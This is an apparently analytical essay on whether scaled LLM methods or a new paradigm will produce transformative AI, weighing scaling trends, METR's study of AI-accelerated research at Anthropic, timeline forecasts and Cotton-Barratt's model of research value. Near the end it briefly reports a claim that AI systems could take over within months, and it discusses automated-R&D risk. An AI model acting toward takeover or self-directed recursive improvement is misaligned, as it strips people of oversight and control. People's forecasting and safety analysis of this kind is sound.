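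The efficiency figure is less reliable than it looks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three estimates, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months, nearly agree only by coincidence. Two of them measure the cost of training, and the post finds both misleading for different reasons. The other measures the cost of running a finished model, which has fallen mostly because developers train small models to imitate ever better large ones. Most of the measured gain in training efficiency also seems to come from a single change, the move from older recurrent networks to transformers. That still supports the historical claim under the middle definition of current methods, but a forecaster who had used a narrow definition in 2016 would have had to count the transformer as a new method.

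Shah and colleagues base their claim about future growth mainly on a study by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch asked whether a developer could run a training job of 2 × 10²⁹ operations in 2030, about 10,000 times as large as the one for OpenAI's GPT-4. It considered electricity, chips, data and the minimum time that information takes to pass through a network, and concluded that none of these would rule it out. The job would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, so someone would also have to be willing to spend that much. Fourfold yearly growth is faster than the spread of mobile phones at its peak, when adoption was doubling each year. DeepMind claims only that fourfold growth can plausibly continue for five years, and Albanie told Filan that the plan doesn't depend on what happens afterwards.

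Recent progress has required less computation per model than this picture implies. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. By the Epoch study's figures, that is less than about five times the computation used to train GPT-4. Yet some of those models were the most capable in the world when they were released. A shortage of power or chips might therefore slow progress with current methods without stopping it.

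The hardest of the three claims to establish in advance is that growth will keep producing gains. Shah and colleagues said only that they would be surprised if it didn't. The best later evidence is about pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. A model's pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported this loss for the company's models on a fixed sample of its own code. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. Models below 0.8 developed what the company calls transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and a model at about 0.76 began to resolve mathematical questions that had been open for years.

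Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. For METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Anyone who watched only the loss through 2025 could therefore reasonably have concluded that pretraining had stalled, shortly before progress sped up.

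OpenAI attributes the bend mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, with a smaller contribution from AI itself. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) gives a more deflationary version, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years' worth of ordinary human research at once, using computing power that had piled up in the meantime. If so, the steep part is a one-off catch-up, and extrapolating far from it would be a mistake. Zvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape could be a measurement artefact, though Zvi doubts it. The sample of code is small, and OpenAI changed the way it splits text into units between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

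Under either of the first two explanations, pretraining stalled for years and then improved again without a new method. That should make people slower to read the next stall as a wall, though it doesn't rule out a wall further on.

Abilities also kept improving during the stall, mainly because developers found another way to use computation: reinforcement learning, which they apply after pretraining and which the pretraining loss doesn't capture. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but o3 scored 149 on an index of capability and GPT-4o scored 127.

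Those gains may be narrow. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models on three of four measures. The exception was an index based on a test in which models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions. If so, some of the acceleration reflects what developers chose to train for, and progress has sped up less on other tasks.

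### Could a new method overtake them?

DeepMind's claims that new methods won't displace current ones are weaker than its claims that current methods won't hit a wall. One of them, that people will have little incentive to look for alternatives, holds only if current methods keep improving. If progress stalled, money and talent would move elsewhere, so someone who expects a wall should also expect more competition from new methods.

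Current methods do have a head start. Shah and colleagues report that the cost of training a leading system grew 2.4 times a year between 2016 and 2024, and that universities and companies have trained a large workforce in the relevant skills. They argue that equipment designed for current methods would be hard to use as efficiently with a new one. But a head start in money protects current methods only from rivals that need a lot of money. If Byrnes is right that the decisive idea could need at most 30 person-years of work, a small group could develop it without a comparable budget. Shah and colleagues also note that the rising cost of current methods gives people a growing reason to look for something cheaper.

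The absence of a mature alternative is also weak evidence, because a new method would probably look unimpressive until shortly before it worked. Shah and colleagues give two examples of what would break their assumption, brain emulation and systems that hardly learn, but neither is what today's critics have in mind. Shah and colleagues admit that the argument isn't decisive, because science has changed paradigms many times and they can't know about everything people are working on.

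Filan suggested using Laplace's rule of succession to roughly estimate the risk of a paradigm change. The rule estimates how likely an event is from how often it has happened so far, assuming no prior knowledge of its rate. After about twelve years without a change, Filan put the chance of one at around one in twelve a year. The exact rule adds two imaginary years to the record, one with a change and one without, which gives one in fourteen. That figure falls slightly with each further year without a change, so the chance of five more such years is 13/18, or about 72 percent.

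The rule's estimate depends on what counts as a change. Those twelve years included the invention of the transformer in 2017 and the first reasoning models in 2024. On the narrow definition both are changes, and the rule then gives only a 35 percent chance of five more years without another. The rule also treats all years alike, although far more people work on AI now than in 2013, and AI agents have begun to help them. It is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing else, but they should expect to revise its estimate.

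### The sceptics and their predictions

Dileep George, an AI and neuroscience researcher who joined DeepMind in 2022, compares LLMs to airships. In the early 1900s, the zeppelin companies were big and successful, while the Wright brothers were building a machine that performed far worse but would eventually overtake airships. George compares himself to the Wrights. Like Byrnes, he suspects that the key to general intelligence is the learning algorithm of the human cortex, which seems to use much the same machinery for sight, movement and language.

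The airship analogy is a good answer to DeepMind's claims about investment and the lack of a mature rival, since the zeppelin companies could have made the same claims. But it gives no reason to think that LLMs will be superseded as airships were. To support that conclusion, the critics need to name something that current methods can't do.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks that predicting text won't give a machine an adequate understanding of the physical world. He left Meta in late 2025 to start a company building systems that learn how the world behaves. Byrnes and George have pointed to innovative science, and to founding and running companies without human help, as tests for LLMs. Byrnes is less confident than the other prominent critics, and has said he expects LLMs to fall short but might be wrong. He no longer predicts a plateau, so a single impressive result can't easily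 refute him.

Many AI researchers shared these doubts before 2026. For its 2025 report on the future of AI research, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, and 76 percent said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. This is the best-known statistic on the critics' side, and it seems to contradict Byrnes's estimate that nearly everyone in AI safety sees LLMs as leading to superintelligence.

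But the two describe different groups, and Byrnes's estimate is a guess. A survey respondent could take "scaling up" to mean making the same systems bigger, say no, and still expect deep learning to reach AGI after a few improvements. The survey therefore fits the narrow definition best and is weaker evidence about the middle one. The survey also predates most of the relevant evidence.

Some of that evidence concerns learning new concepts on the spot, which even DeepMind's safety researchers thought current systems did poorly. Shah and colleagues left certain risks for later partly for this reason, and they cited the ARC-AGI tests, whose designers look for puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI. The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, puts the player in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. When ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and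 the leading models scored under 1 percent. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3 percent on the standard setup. Astra scored 100 percent on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

That is a very large change in eight months, and it came from systems that developers still build by pretraining and reinforcement learning. Together with the mathematical results, it makes the claim that "LLMs can't do anything really new" very hard to defend. The critics have a stronger case about work that is long, messy and hard to score.

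In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), Marcus objected to METR's widely shared graph of "time horizons", which shows the length of software task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. The latest figure was sixteen hours. Marcus argued that success half the time isn't reliability, that skill at software isn't general intelligence, and that much of the recent improvement probably came from symbolic tools, such as code interpreters and automatic checking, rather than from bigger models. The point about tools counts only against the narrow definition. DeepMind's definition includes tools, and an AI that transformed the world with the help of a code interpreter would still need aligning.

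His point about reliability has held up better. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argued in November that AI performs much worse inside companies than benchmarks imply, and that the gap is growing. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI could complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's graph would suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. They succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of the time at writing certain kinds of code for running models.

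In March, though, the agents had completed just 23 percent of the two-to-four-hour tasks and 13 percent of the longer ones. Naam's figures are a good reason to distrust a forecast of superintelligence next spring, but a much weaker reason to expect current methods to fall short of transformative AI. Success rates that double in seven months don't suggest that progress is stalling.

### Do better algorithms count as scaling?

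A critic can reply that current methods are advancing because people keep changing them. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. This gives the reply some unexpected support, since he helped discover the scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. If "scaled current methods" meant only the same algorithms with more computation, most of the progress of 2026 would support the critics.

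The contributions of algorithms and computation are hard to separate. Kaplan still calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers discover which ideas work by trying them on a large scale. Many ideas also help only at that scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for a design called mixture of experts, in which each piece of text activates only part of the network. The design might make a training run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient, but a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. The fourfold gain shouldn't be credited to the algorithm alone, because the algorithm would have been of little use on a small computer.

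A better test is whether the new algorithm would still fit Christiano's definition of prosaic AGI, which excludes only fundamentally new ideas. Mixture of experts, better data and more stable training all pass easily. Reasoning models are a harder case. Developers used reinforcement learning, an existing technique, to reward an existing network for reaching right answers after thinking at length. In 2016 Christiano had already described powerful AI trained by reinforcement learning, so it would be odd to call this a new method, even though it changed the models' abilities more than years of pretraining had. An algorithm that learned continually from experience, by a rule unlike anything in deep learning, would fail the test.

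Automated research could make that sort of departure more likely. OpenAI notes that deep learning has a long history of simple insights that people missed for years, and thinks AI might find many such insights at once. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes a METR investigation that found Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the speedup, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

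The cause is in dispute. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), points out that OpenAI's models had a similar doubling in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to explain it, and that reasoning training was presumably the cause. Anthropic may have had the same one-time boost a year later. If so, AI is contributing less to the search for new algorithms than one would infer from METR's figures.

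If LLMs invented a successor that worked on different principles, the critics would have been right that the final system wouldn't be an LLM. But current methods would already have produced AI that could do some of the most important research in history, and people would have had to trust it while it designed something more powerful. In deciding what to study, this case therefore counts mostly as one where current methods produce transformative AI.

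### How much of the critics' premise survives

The charge holds only if current methods are not the likely route to transformative AI. That is probably true on the narrow definition of current methods, since developers' own records show that they have already had to do more than scale up. On the middle definition, it has become hard to defend. A critic now has to expect either that current methods will hit a limit that isn't yet visible, after a year in which they got past an apparent one, or that a rival method will succeed, though nobody has yet shown one to work.

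A rough calculation can combine the two risks. Suppose someone thinks current methods have an 80 percent chance of avoiding a wall and would need five more years to produce transformative AI. Laplace's rule gives a 72 percent chance that no new paradigm displaces them in that time, so their chance of producing transformative AI before being displaced is 0.8 × 0.72, or about 58 percent. For a sceptic who puts the chance of avoiding a wall at only 30 percent, the result is about 22 percent. Neither input is a measurement, and multiplying them ignores the link between hitting a wall and being displaced, but the calculation shows how pessimistic a critic has to be to conclude that current methods are unlikely to produce transformative AI.

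In the running example, an hour of work does five times as much good if current methods suffice, so the two kinds of work have equal expected value when the chance that current methods suffice is one in six. A critic who accepts the same figure for displacement must be at least 77 percent sure of a wall to put the chance below that. If the chance were 58 percent, the next hour should go to current methods even if an hour did equal good in both cases, and the urgency reply wouldn't be needed.

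That still leaves a 42 percent chance of something else, which is a lot to ignore. Byrnes now argues for studying brain-like AGI much as Christiano once did for prosaic AGI, and says that researchers who give brain-like AGI more than a 10 percent chance should agree that it is worth thinking through. Most of the evidence from 2026 is compatible with AGI eventually having the brain-like design he expects.

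The calculation also depends heavily on the assumption that current methods would need five years to produce transformative AI. If they needed fifteen, their chance of lasting that long would fall from 72 percent to 46 percent, and their overall chance of producing it first would fall from 58 percent to 37 percent.

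## Estimating how the date depends on the method

The urgency reply assumes that transformative AI will come soon if current methods suffice and later if it takes a new method. Neither claim has to be certain. The table below gives made-up probabilities for someone who moderately believes both. "Soon" means within five years, by the end of 2031, and "later" means after that but within thirty years.

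| | Soon | Later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current methods | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| New method | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Neither within thirty years | | | 0.20 |

The total for current methods is halfway between the earlier results of 58 percent for an optimist about scaling and 22 percent for a sceptic.

Someone with these beliefs thinks the two methods are equally likely. But if they learned that transformative AI would arrive soon, they should assign current methods a probability of 0.30/0.35, or 86 percent. If they learned that it would arrive later, the probability should be 0.10/0.45, or 22 percent. Christiano reasoned the same way in 2016, without numbers, when he claimed that early AGI is especially likely to be prosaic.

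The 86 percent depends only on the two figures in the "soon" column. If the chance of a new method arriving soon were 0.15, current methods would account for 67 percent of the early cases. If it were 0.30, the two rows would be identical and the date would be independent of the method. So the link between method and date depends mostly on how small that chance is.

If 2031 ends without transformative AI, the "soon" column no longer applies, and the same person should put 15 percent on current methods and 54 percent on a new one.

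### Why current methods would come first

Current methods improve partly through growing computation. Epoch AI found that this growth could continue at its current pace until 2030, but the cost of a leading training run has been rising 2.4-fold a year, according to figures cited by Shah and colleagues. If a run cost $200 billion in 2030 and costs kept rising at that rate, a run in 2035 would cost about $16 trillion, more than a tenth of what the world now produces in a year. Nobody will pay that for one model, so the growth in computation will have to slow. If current methods need only more computation, they will therefore get much of it in the next few years.

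This argument is weaker if progress comes mainly from better algorithms, as Kaplan reports it has at Anthropic. Researchers could keep finding better algorithms after spending levelled off, so current methods might succeed in 2040. That is a reason to put more than 0.10 in the "current methods, later" cell. Doing so wouldn't change the 86 percent, but it would weaken the claim that current methods will succeed soon if they succeed at all.

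A new method would take longer because somebody still has to find the idea, show that it works and persuade people to fund it. Shah and colleagues note that basic research on alternatives usually takes longer to pay off, and that companies that switched would risk stranding equipment they have already bought. Some leading researchers on new methods also expect slow progress. LeCun said in 2024 that his own programme would need at least a decade, and probably much more, to reach human-level AI. He has also told people to distrust anyone, including him, who promises AGI in ten years. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning who is pursuing a different programme, gave a 25 percent chance that we will understand intelligence by 2030, though understanding it may not be the same as being able to build it.

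We can roughly estimate the "new method, soon" cell from Alexander's 25 percent chance of another advance as big as deep learning. Suppose this chance covers five years (he said three to five), the discovery is equally likely to come at any time in that period, and it matters only if current methods haven't already succeeded (probability 0.70). The estimate then depends on how long people need to turn the idea into transformative AI.

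| Time from idea to transformative AI | Chance of a new method soon | Current methods' share of early cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.175 | 63% |
| 2 years | 0.105 | 74% |
| About 3½ years | 0.05 | 86% |
| 5 years or more | 0 | 100% |

LLMs took about five years to get from the first examples in 2018 to GPT-4, which wasn't transformative AI. Someone who expects a new method to develop at that speed should assign almost no probability to it producing transformative AI early. Even if a new method needed no development time, current methods would account for most of the cases in which transformative AI arrives early. Their share would fall to half only if the chance of finding the idea for a new method within five years were about 43 percent.

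### Byrnes on sudden arrival

Byrnes thinks a new method would need very little development once it began to look promising. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues from the learning algorithm of the human cortex. The brain's design has to be simple enough to fit in a fairly small genome, yet people with that design invented farming, science and rockets, which have no obvious connection to survival on the African savannah. Nobody knows how the algorithm works, so Byrnes concludes that at least one very powerful way of learning remains undiscovered. He guesses that it would need so little computation that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level AI from scratch.

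Byrnes also thinks most of the work would be over before anybody noticed. LLMs learn mainly by imitating human text, so they became useful long before they could do research. A brain-like AI wouldn't become useful early in this way. It would be more like AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but making it far better than any human takes little more. A brain-like method could therefore look like an unpromising academic niche until shortly before it produced superintelligence. Byrnes estimates this interval at zero to two years. It could be zero because a single training run might take the method all the way to superintelligence.

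A sudden arrival may still be years away. In mid-2025 Byrnes guessed that the new method would arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years", which means between 2030 and 2050, and he doubted that anyone would manage it in under five. So even he puts most of his probability on a later date and largely accepts the premise that other routes take longer. But most supporters of the urgency reply tend to imagine that a new method will become visible in time for people to study it, while Byrnes thinks the field could look much the same two years before superintelligence as it did twenty years before.

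In a long comment under the post, one commenter disputes that progress would be so sudden. Modern LLMs have a simple core too, the commenter argues, and a thirty-page guide could explain most of it, but they still took many years of research. People would first build weak, inefficient versions of the new method, combine them with LLMs and run them on the largest computers available. So the commenter expects someone with a big cluster to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anybody can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. By the commenter's estimate, AlphaZero also needed something like 30 to 300 times more computation to get from a skilled human's level to a strongly superhuman one.

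Byrnes had asked what could slow progress once the method was clearly working. The commenter answers that early versions might need a thousand times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and that researchers would need time to close that gap in efficiency.

The commenter has the stronger argument about how technologies usually develop, and Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this size are rare. But the commenter also mentions that the big data centres built for LLMs might still be available. Shah and colleagues had argued that a new method would struggle to use such equipment efficiently. If the method could use it even inefficiently, the money spent on LLMs would shorten its development.

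### AI that invents its successor

Systems built with current methods might also find the new method. A commenter on Byrnes's reply to George saw no way to rule this out in advance. The commenter thought scaling LLMs to around 10²⁹ operations might produce a system that was clunky and unsuitable for many purposes but just good enough to develop a better design within one or two more years.

Byrnes replies in *Foom & Doom 1* that he expects LLMs to help with the discovery only in the way search engines and programming libraries already do. He adds that if he is wrong, he isn't sure he cares, because nearly everyone in alignment is already working on the period before the new method, and he wants to work on the period after it.

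It is hard to say where the table should put futures in which LLMs quickly design something that works on different principles. Suppose they make up a third of the 0.30 for "current methods, soon". If we classify them by the system that does the designing, current methods account for 0.30/0.35, or 86 percent, of the early cases. If we classify them by the system that people finally have to align, the figure is 0.20/0.35, or 57 percent. The dates are the same either way. The first figure is the right one for someone working out how to check the research of AI agents, and the second is right for someone who studies the insides of LLMs because superintelligence might have similar insides.

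LLMs could also speed up human researchers without replacing them. If the search for new ideas went twice as fast, five years would yield ten years' worth of searching, and Alexander's 25 percent would rise to 44 percent. If a new method also needed no development time, it would be about as likely to arrive soon as current methods are. This is an upper limit, because faster research would help current methods too, and they are already much closer to the goal.

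### How much AI speeds up AI research

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's 11-week investigation at Anthropic. METR examined test results for released and unreleased models, training computation, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about fifteen people (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It found that the pace of progress there had increased by a factor of 1.9 since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training computation hadn't caused the acceleration, and it tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. If that is right, AI by itself was making progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

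This surprised some well-informed people. Zvi notes that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

The estimate is fragile, though. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. It also depends on unreleased models. Zvi says that someone who looked only at the public ones could still argue for a single jump with no lasting change of pace. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR acknowledged that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Employees reported in informal polls that the best internal model made them about twelve times as productive, but METR treated this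 as very weak evidence. Outsiders can't check much of the rest, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The kind of help AI was giving matters for the table. Anthropic's researchers used it mainly as an assistant. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a statement by Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, that METR had concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. So the evidence shows AI helping people improve current methods on tasks with clear answers, but not coming up with the kind of basic idea that a new method would need. For now, the acceleration is mainly a reason to put more probability on current methods succeeding soon.

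That could change quickly. METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. But its understanding of what might slow progress changed several times during the study, and it wasn't confident that the next twelve months would be free of major bottlenecks. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, and also thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

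Google DeepMind has given conflicting accounts of how much AI contributes to its progress. In October 2026, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that the company had seen no significant speedup, even though AI wrote most of its production code. At the end of November, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, had said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains. Both statements could be true if progress is getting harder and the company now needs AI's help just to keep up its old pace, or the situation may have changed within a few weeks. Either way, Anthropic's figure may not hold for the whole industry.

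### Walls and displacement

Shah and colleagues expect that if current methods stall, much of DeepMind's safety research will become less relevant, but its plan will "fail relatively gracefully", because AI will barely be getting more capable and the world will need the safeguards less. If a new method replaces current ones, they expect that many of the plans will no longer be appropriate and that DeepMind will have to "fundamentally reconsider" its approach.

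The urgency reply is stronger if LLMs stall than if a new method soon overtakes them. Suppose alignment researchers spend five years on LLMs. If LLMs then stop improving, the researchers lose five years of work but still have time to study whatever comes next. If a new method overtakes LLMs during those five years, they also lose time they could have spent studying it.

A wall is also easier to notice than displacement, because test scores flatten and investors complain. People can misread these signs, as did anyone who took the long stall in OpenAI's pretraining loss for the end of progress, but displacement may not produce any. On Byrnes's account, LLMs can keep improving, making money and attracting researchers until something else overtakes them. A researcher who plans to switch when LLMs plateau might therefore never see a plateau.

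For this reason, the urgency reply doesn't cover all of the 0.35 for "new method, later". In some of those futures, LLMs stall around 2030, researchers start looking for alternatives, and they develop a new method publicly over the next ten years. The reply handles these well. In others, LLMs keep improving and a new method appears in 2040 with little warning. There would have been many years to prepare for it, but hardly anyone would have had a reason to. If the 0.35 divides equally between the two, the reply fails to cover 0.05 + 0.175 = 0.225, or more than a fifth of the total probability.

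DeepMind's plan partly applies the urgency reply. Its researchers find it plausible that very powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they look for "anytime" safety measures, which a developer could quickly add to existing systems, and leave slower foundational work out of the plan. They also assume that AI won't make large jumps in general ability unless computation and research effort grow a great deal too. Byrnes expects something close to a single step from today's chatbots to a system that makes all human work obsolete. If that step happened, the DeepMind researchers think it very likely that they would have failed to foresee some major problem.

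### What the forecasts assume

Older forecasts, several of which Shah and colleagues list, mostly didn't specify a method. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' combined answers put the chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047 at 50 percent. A year earlier, the date had been 2060. In 2021, Davidson deliberately ignored how AI might develop and used only the track record of comparable technologies to estimate an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036. Forecasts like these don't show which column a particular method belongs in.

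The best-known recent forecasts are much earlier, and they are about current methods. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research rapidly automates itself. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, gives the group's latest forecast for a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly an AI that a company would choose, with no human researchers, over the world's best human researchers with no AI. All the authors now think this will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August, even the author with the earliest forecast gave the superhuman AI researcher only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

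The group's forecasting model shows how much these dates depend on the method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the model estimates how much "effective compute" (computation adjusted for better algorithms) a developer needs to automate coding. Their preferred method starts from how much AI already speeds up software engineers. They subtract one from the speedup, estimate how long the remainder takes to double, and extend the trend until it reaches the level they expect of a fully automated coder. For example, if engineers now worked 1.5 times as fast, the remainder would be 0.5, and the next three doublings would give speedups of 2, 3 and 5.

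This is a sensible way to estimate when current methods will succeed, provided that they keep improving on trend. It can't predict when a new method would arrive, because a method nobody uses yet has no trend to extend. Anyone who accepts the forecast should raise the "current methods, soon" cell well above 0.30, since even the bottom of the 35 to 65 percent range is higher than that, and the forecast covers little more than one year instead of five. Someone who put 0.60 there would already think current methods were the likely route, and wouldn't need the urgency reply to answer the streetlight charge.

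Other forecasters have moved in the same direction but not always as far. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below half, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks some people are overreacting, and points out that a small change in how fast an exponential trend accelerates can move the date a lot. He advises equally against plans that need more time than 2027 allows and plans that fail if the crucial events come later.

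The agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks. Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as the biggest single influence on their new forecast, so the forecast isn't independent of the report. Naam adds that benchmarks favour tasks a computer can mark right or wrong, which makes them a poor guide to messier work. METR's estimate has the same limitation.

Christiano is among those who have become more alarmed. Zvi reports that in November 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI was on course for very rapid progress very soon, and that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. He called for a pause until alignment and security are much better.

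A pause would also change the table. If it moved 0.20 of the probability from "current methods, soon" to "current methods, later", current methods would be just as likely overall, but their share of the early cases would fall from 86 to 67 percent. The pause might do little to delay a new method, because governments would probably enforce it by watching large data centres, and Byrnes expects the new method to need only a few chips. He also complains that campaigns against LLMs help researchers working on the alternatives to present their own work as the safe option.

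## Working out what an hour of work is worth in each case

According to the urgency reply, an hour of work is worth more if AI arrives early, because less work will probably be done in total in that case. Christiano used simple heuristics about diminishing returns to guess that an hour matters perhaps ten times as much if AI arrives within fifteen years. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt 2015), a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had already turned such heuristics into a formula. The formula supports the urgency reply, but applying it to methods as well as dates can also support the critics.

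### Why an hour adds more when the total is small

Suppose nobody knows how hard a research problem is, even to the nearest factor of ten. Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, on which Cotton-Barratt's report builds, treats difficulty as a threshold. People solve the problem once they have done a certain amount of work, and gain nothing before then. Someone this uncertain can spread their belief evenly over the factors of ten. If the problem could take anything from 1 to 10,000 researcher-years, they would put a 25 percent chance on 1 to 10, another 25 percent on 10 to 100, and so on.

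Getting from 1 researcher-year to 10 then buys a 25 percent chance of success for 9 years of work. The next 25 points cost 90 years, and the 25 after that cost 900. In general, if *x* is the least work that could be enough and *y* is the most, the chance that *z* units of work will be enough is

ln(*z*/*x*) ÷ ln(*y*/*x*)

and one more unit adds a chance of

1 ÷ (*z* × ln(*y*/*x*)).

In the example, one more researcher-year adds about 1.1 percentage points when the total is 10 years and about 0.11 when it is 100, so the next hour is worth a tenth as much when the total is ten times larger.

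The total includes all the work people will have done by the time they need the answer. An extra hour makes the difference only if the problem turns out to need slightly more work than it would otherwise have received, so future work by other people counts as much as past work. Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* extends this reasoning from single problems to whole fields, so it can also apply to alignment, which contains many problems.

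To compare an hour aimed at early AI with one aimed at later AI, Cotton-Barratt multiplies the chance of facing each case by the good an hour would do in it. That gives

value of soon ÷ value of later = (probability of soon ÷ probability of later) × (relevance of soon ÷ relevance of later) × (total work later ÷ total work soon).

Relevance is how useful an hour of work is now compared with an hour done once the problem is fully visible. It is usually higher for early cases, because people can see more clearly what they will need. The formula leaves out ln(*y*/*x*), which measures the range of possible difficulties, because it seldom changes the answer much. Even if one problem's difficulty could span six orders of magnitude and the other's only three, including the term would change the ratio only by a factor of two.

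Cotton-Barratt then asked researchers at the institute for estimates. "Soon" meant within twenty years of 2015, and "later" meant in the fifty years after that.

| Ratio | Estimates | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon ÷ later | 8 | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance, soon ÷ later | 5 | 0.5 to 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work, later ÷ soon | 5 | 1.4 to 30 | 10 |
| Work done so far, later ÷ soon | 5 | 1 to 10 | 3 |

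With the medians, the formula gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. By this estimate, an extra hour aimed at early AI is about three times as valuable as one aimed at late AI, even though the researchers thought late AI between four and five times as likely.

That is very thin evidence from at most eight colleagues at one institute, and only their probability estimates came after a discussion. Multiplying all the lowest estimates together gives 0.12, and multiplying all the highest gives 153. Probably nobody held either extreme view, but Cotton-Barratt warned that swapping one person's estimates for another's could reverse the conclusion.

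### When work attracts more work

The last row of estimates comes from a second model. The first model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much people do later, which is hard to believe of a young field, where a good paper can attract ten more researchers. Cotton-Barratt therefore also tried the opposite extreme, in which a field grows exponentially because existing work attracts more. Anyone who adds 1 percent to the work done so far then makes the field 1 percent larger from that point on. With logarithmic returns, 1 percent more work adds the same chance of success however large the total is. The value of an hour therefore doesn't depend on the deadline, only on the probability of each case and the proportion that the hour adds to the work already done.

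This model gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes an hour aimed at later AI about one and a half times as valuable as an hour aimed at early AI. Cotton-Barratt built the two models to err in different directions and expected the truth to lie somewhere between them. The second favors the later case too much, because it assumes the field keeps growing exponentially until people need the answer, however many decades away that is. He concluded that neither kind of work was several orders of magnitude more valuable than the other, that work for the later case was useful mainly for attracting attention and more work, and that the models weakly supported doing more for the early case.

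Some of the inputs have changed a lot since 2015. In the four-cell table of methods and dates, the chance of transformative AI is 0.35 for "soon" and 0.45 for "later", a ratio of 0.78. The table's "soon" ends in 2031 and Cotton-Barratt's ended in 2035, but he called his cut-off somewhat arbitrary. If the other medians still held, the first model would give 11.7 and the second 2.3, so both would now favour work on early AI.

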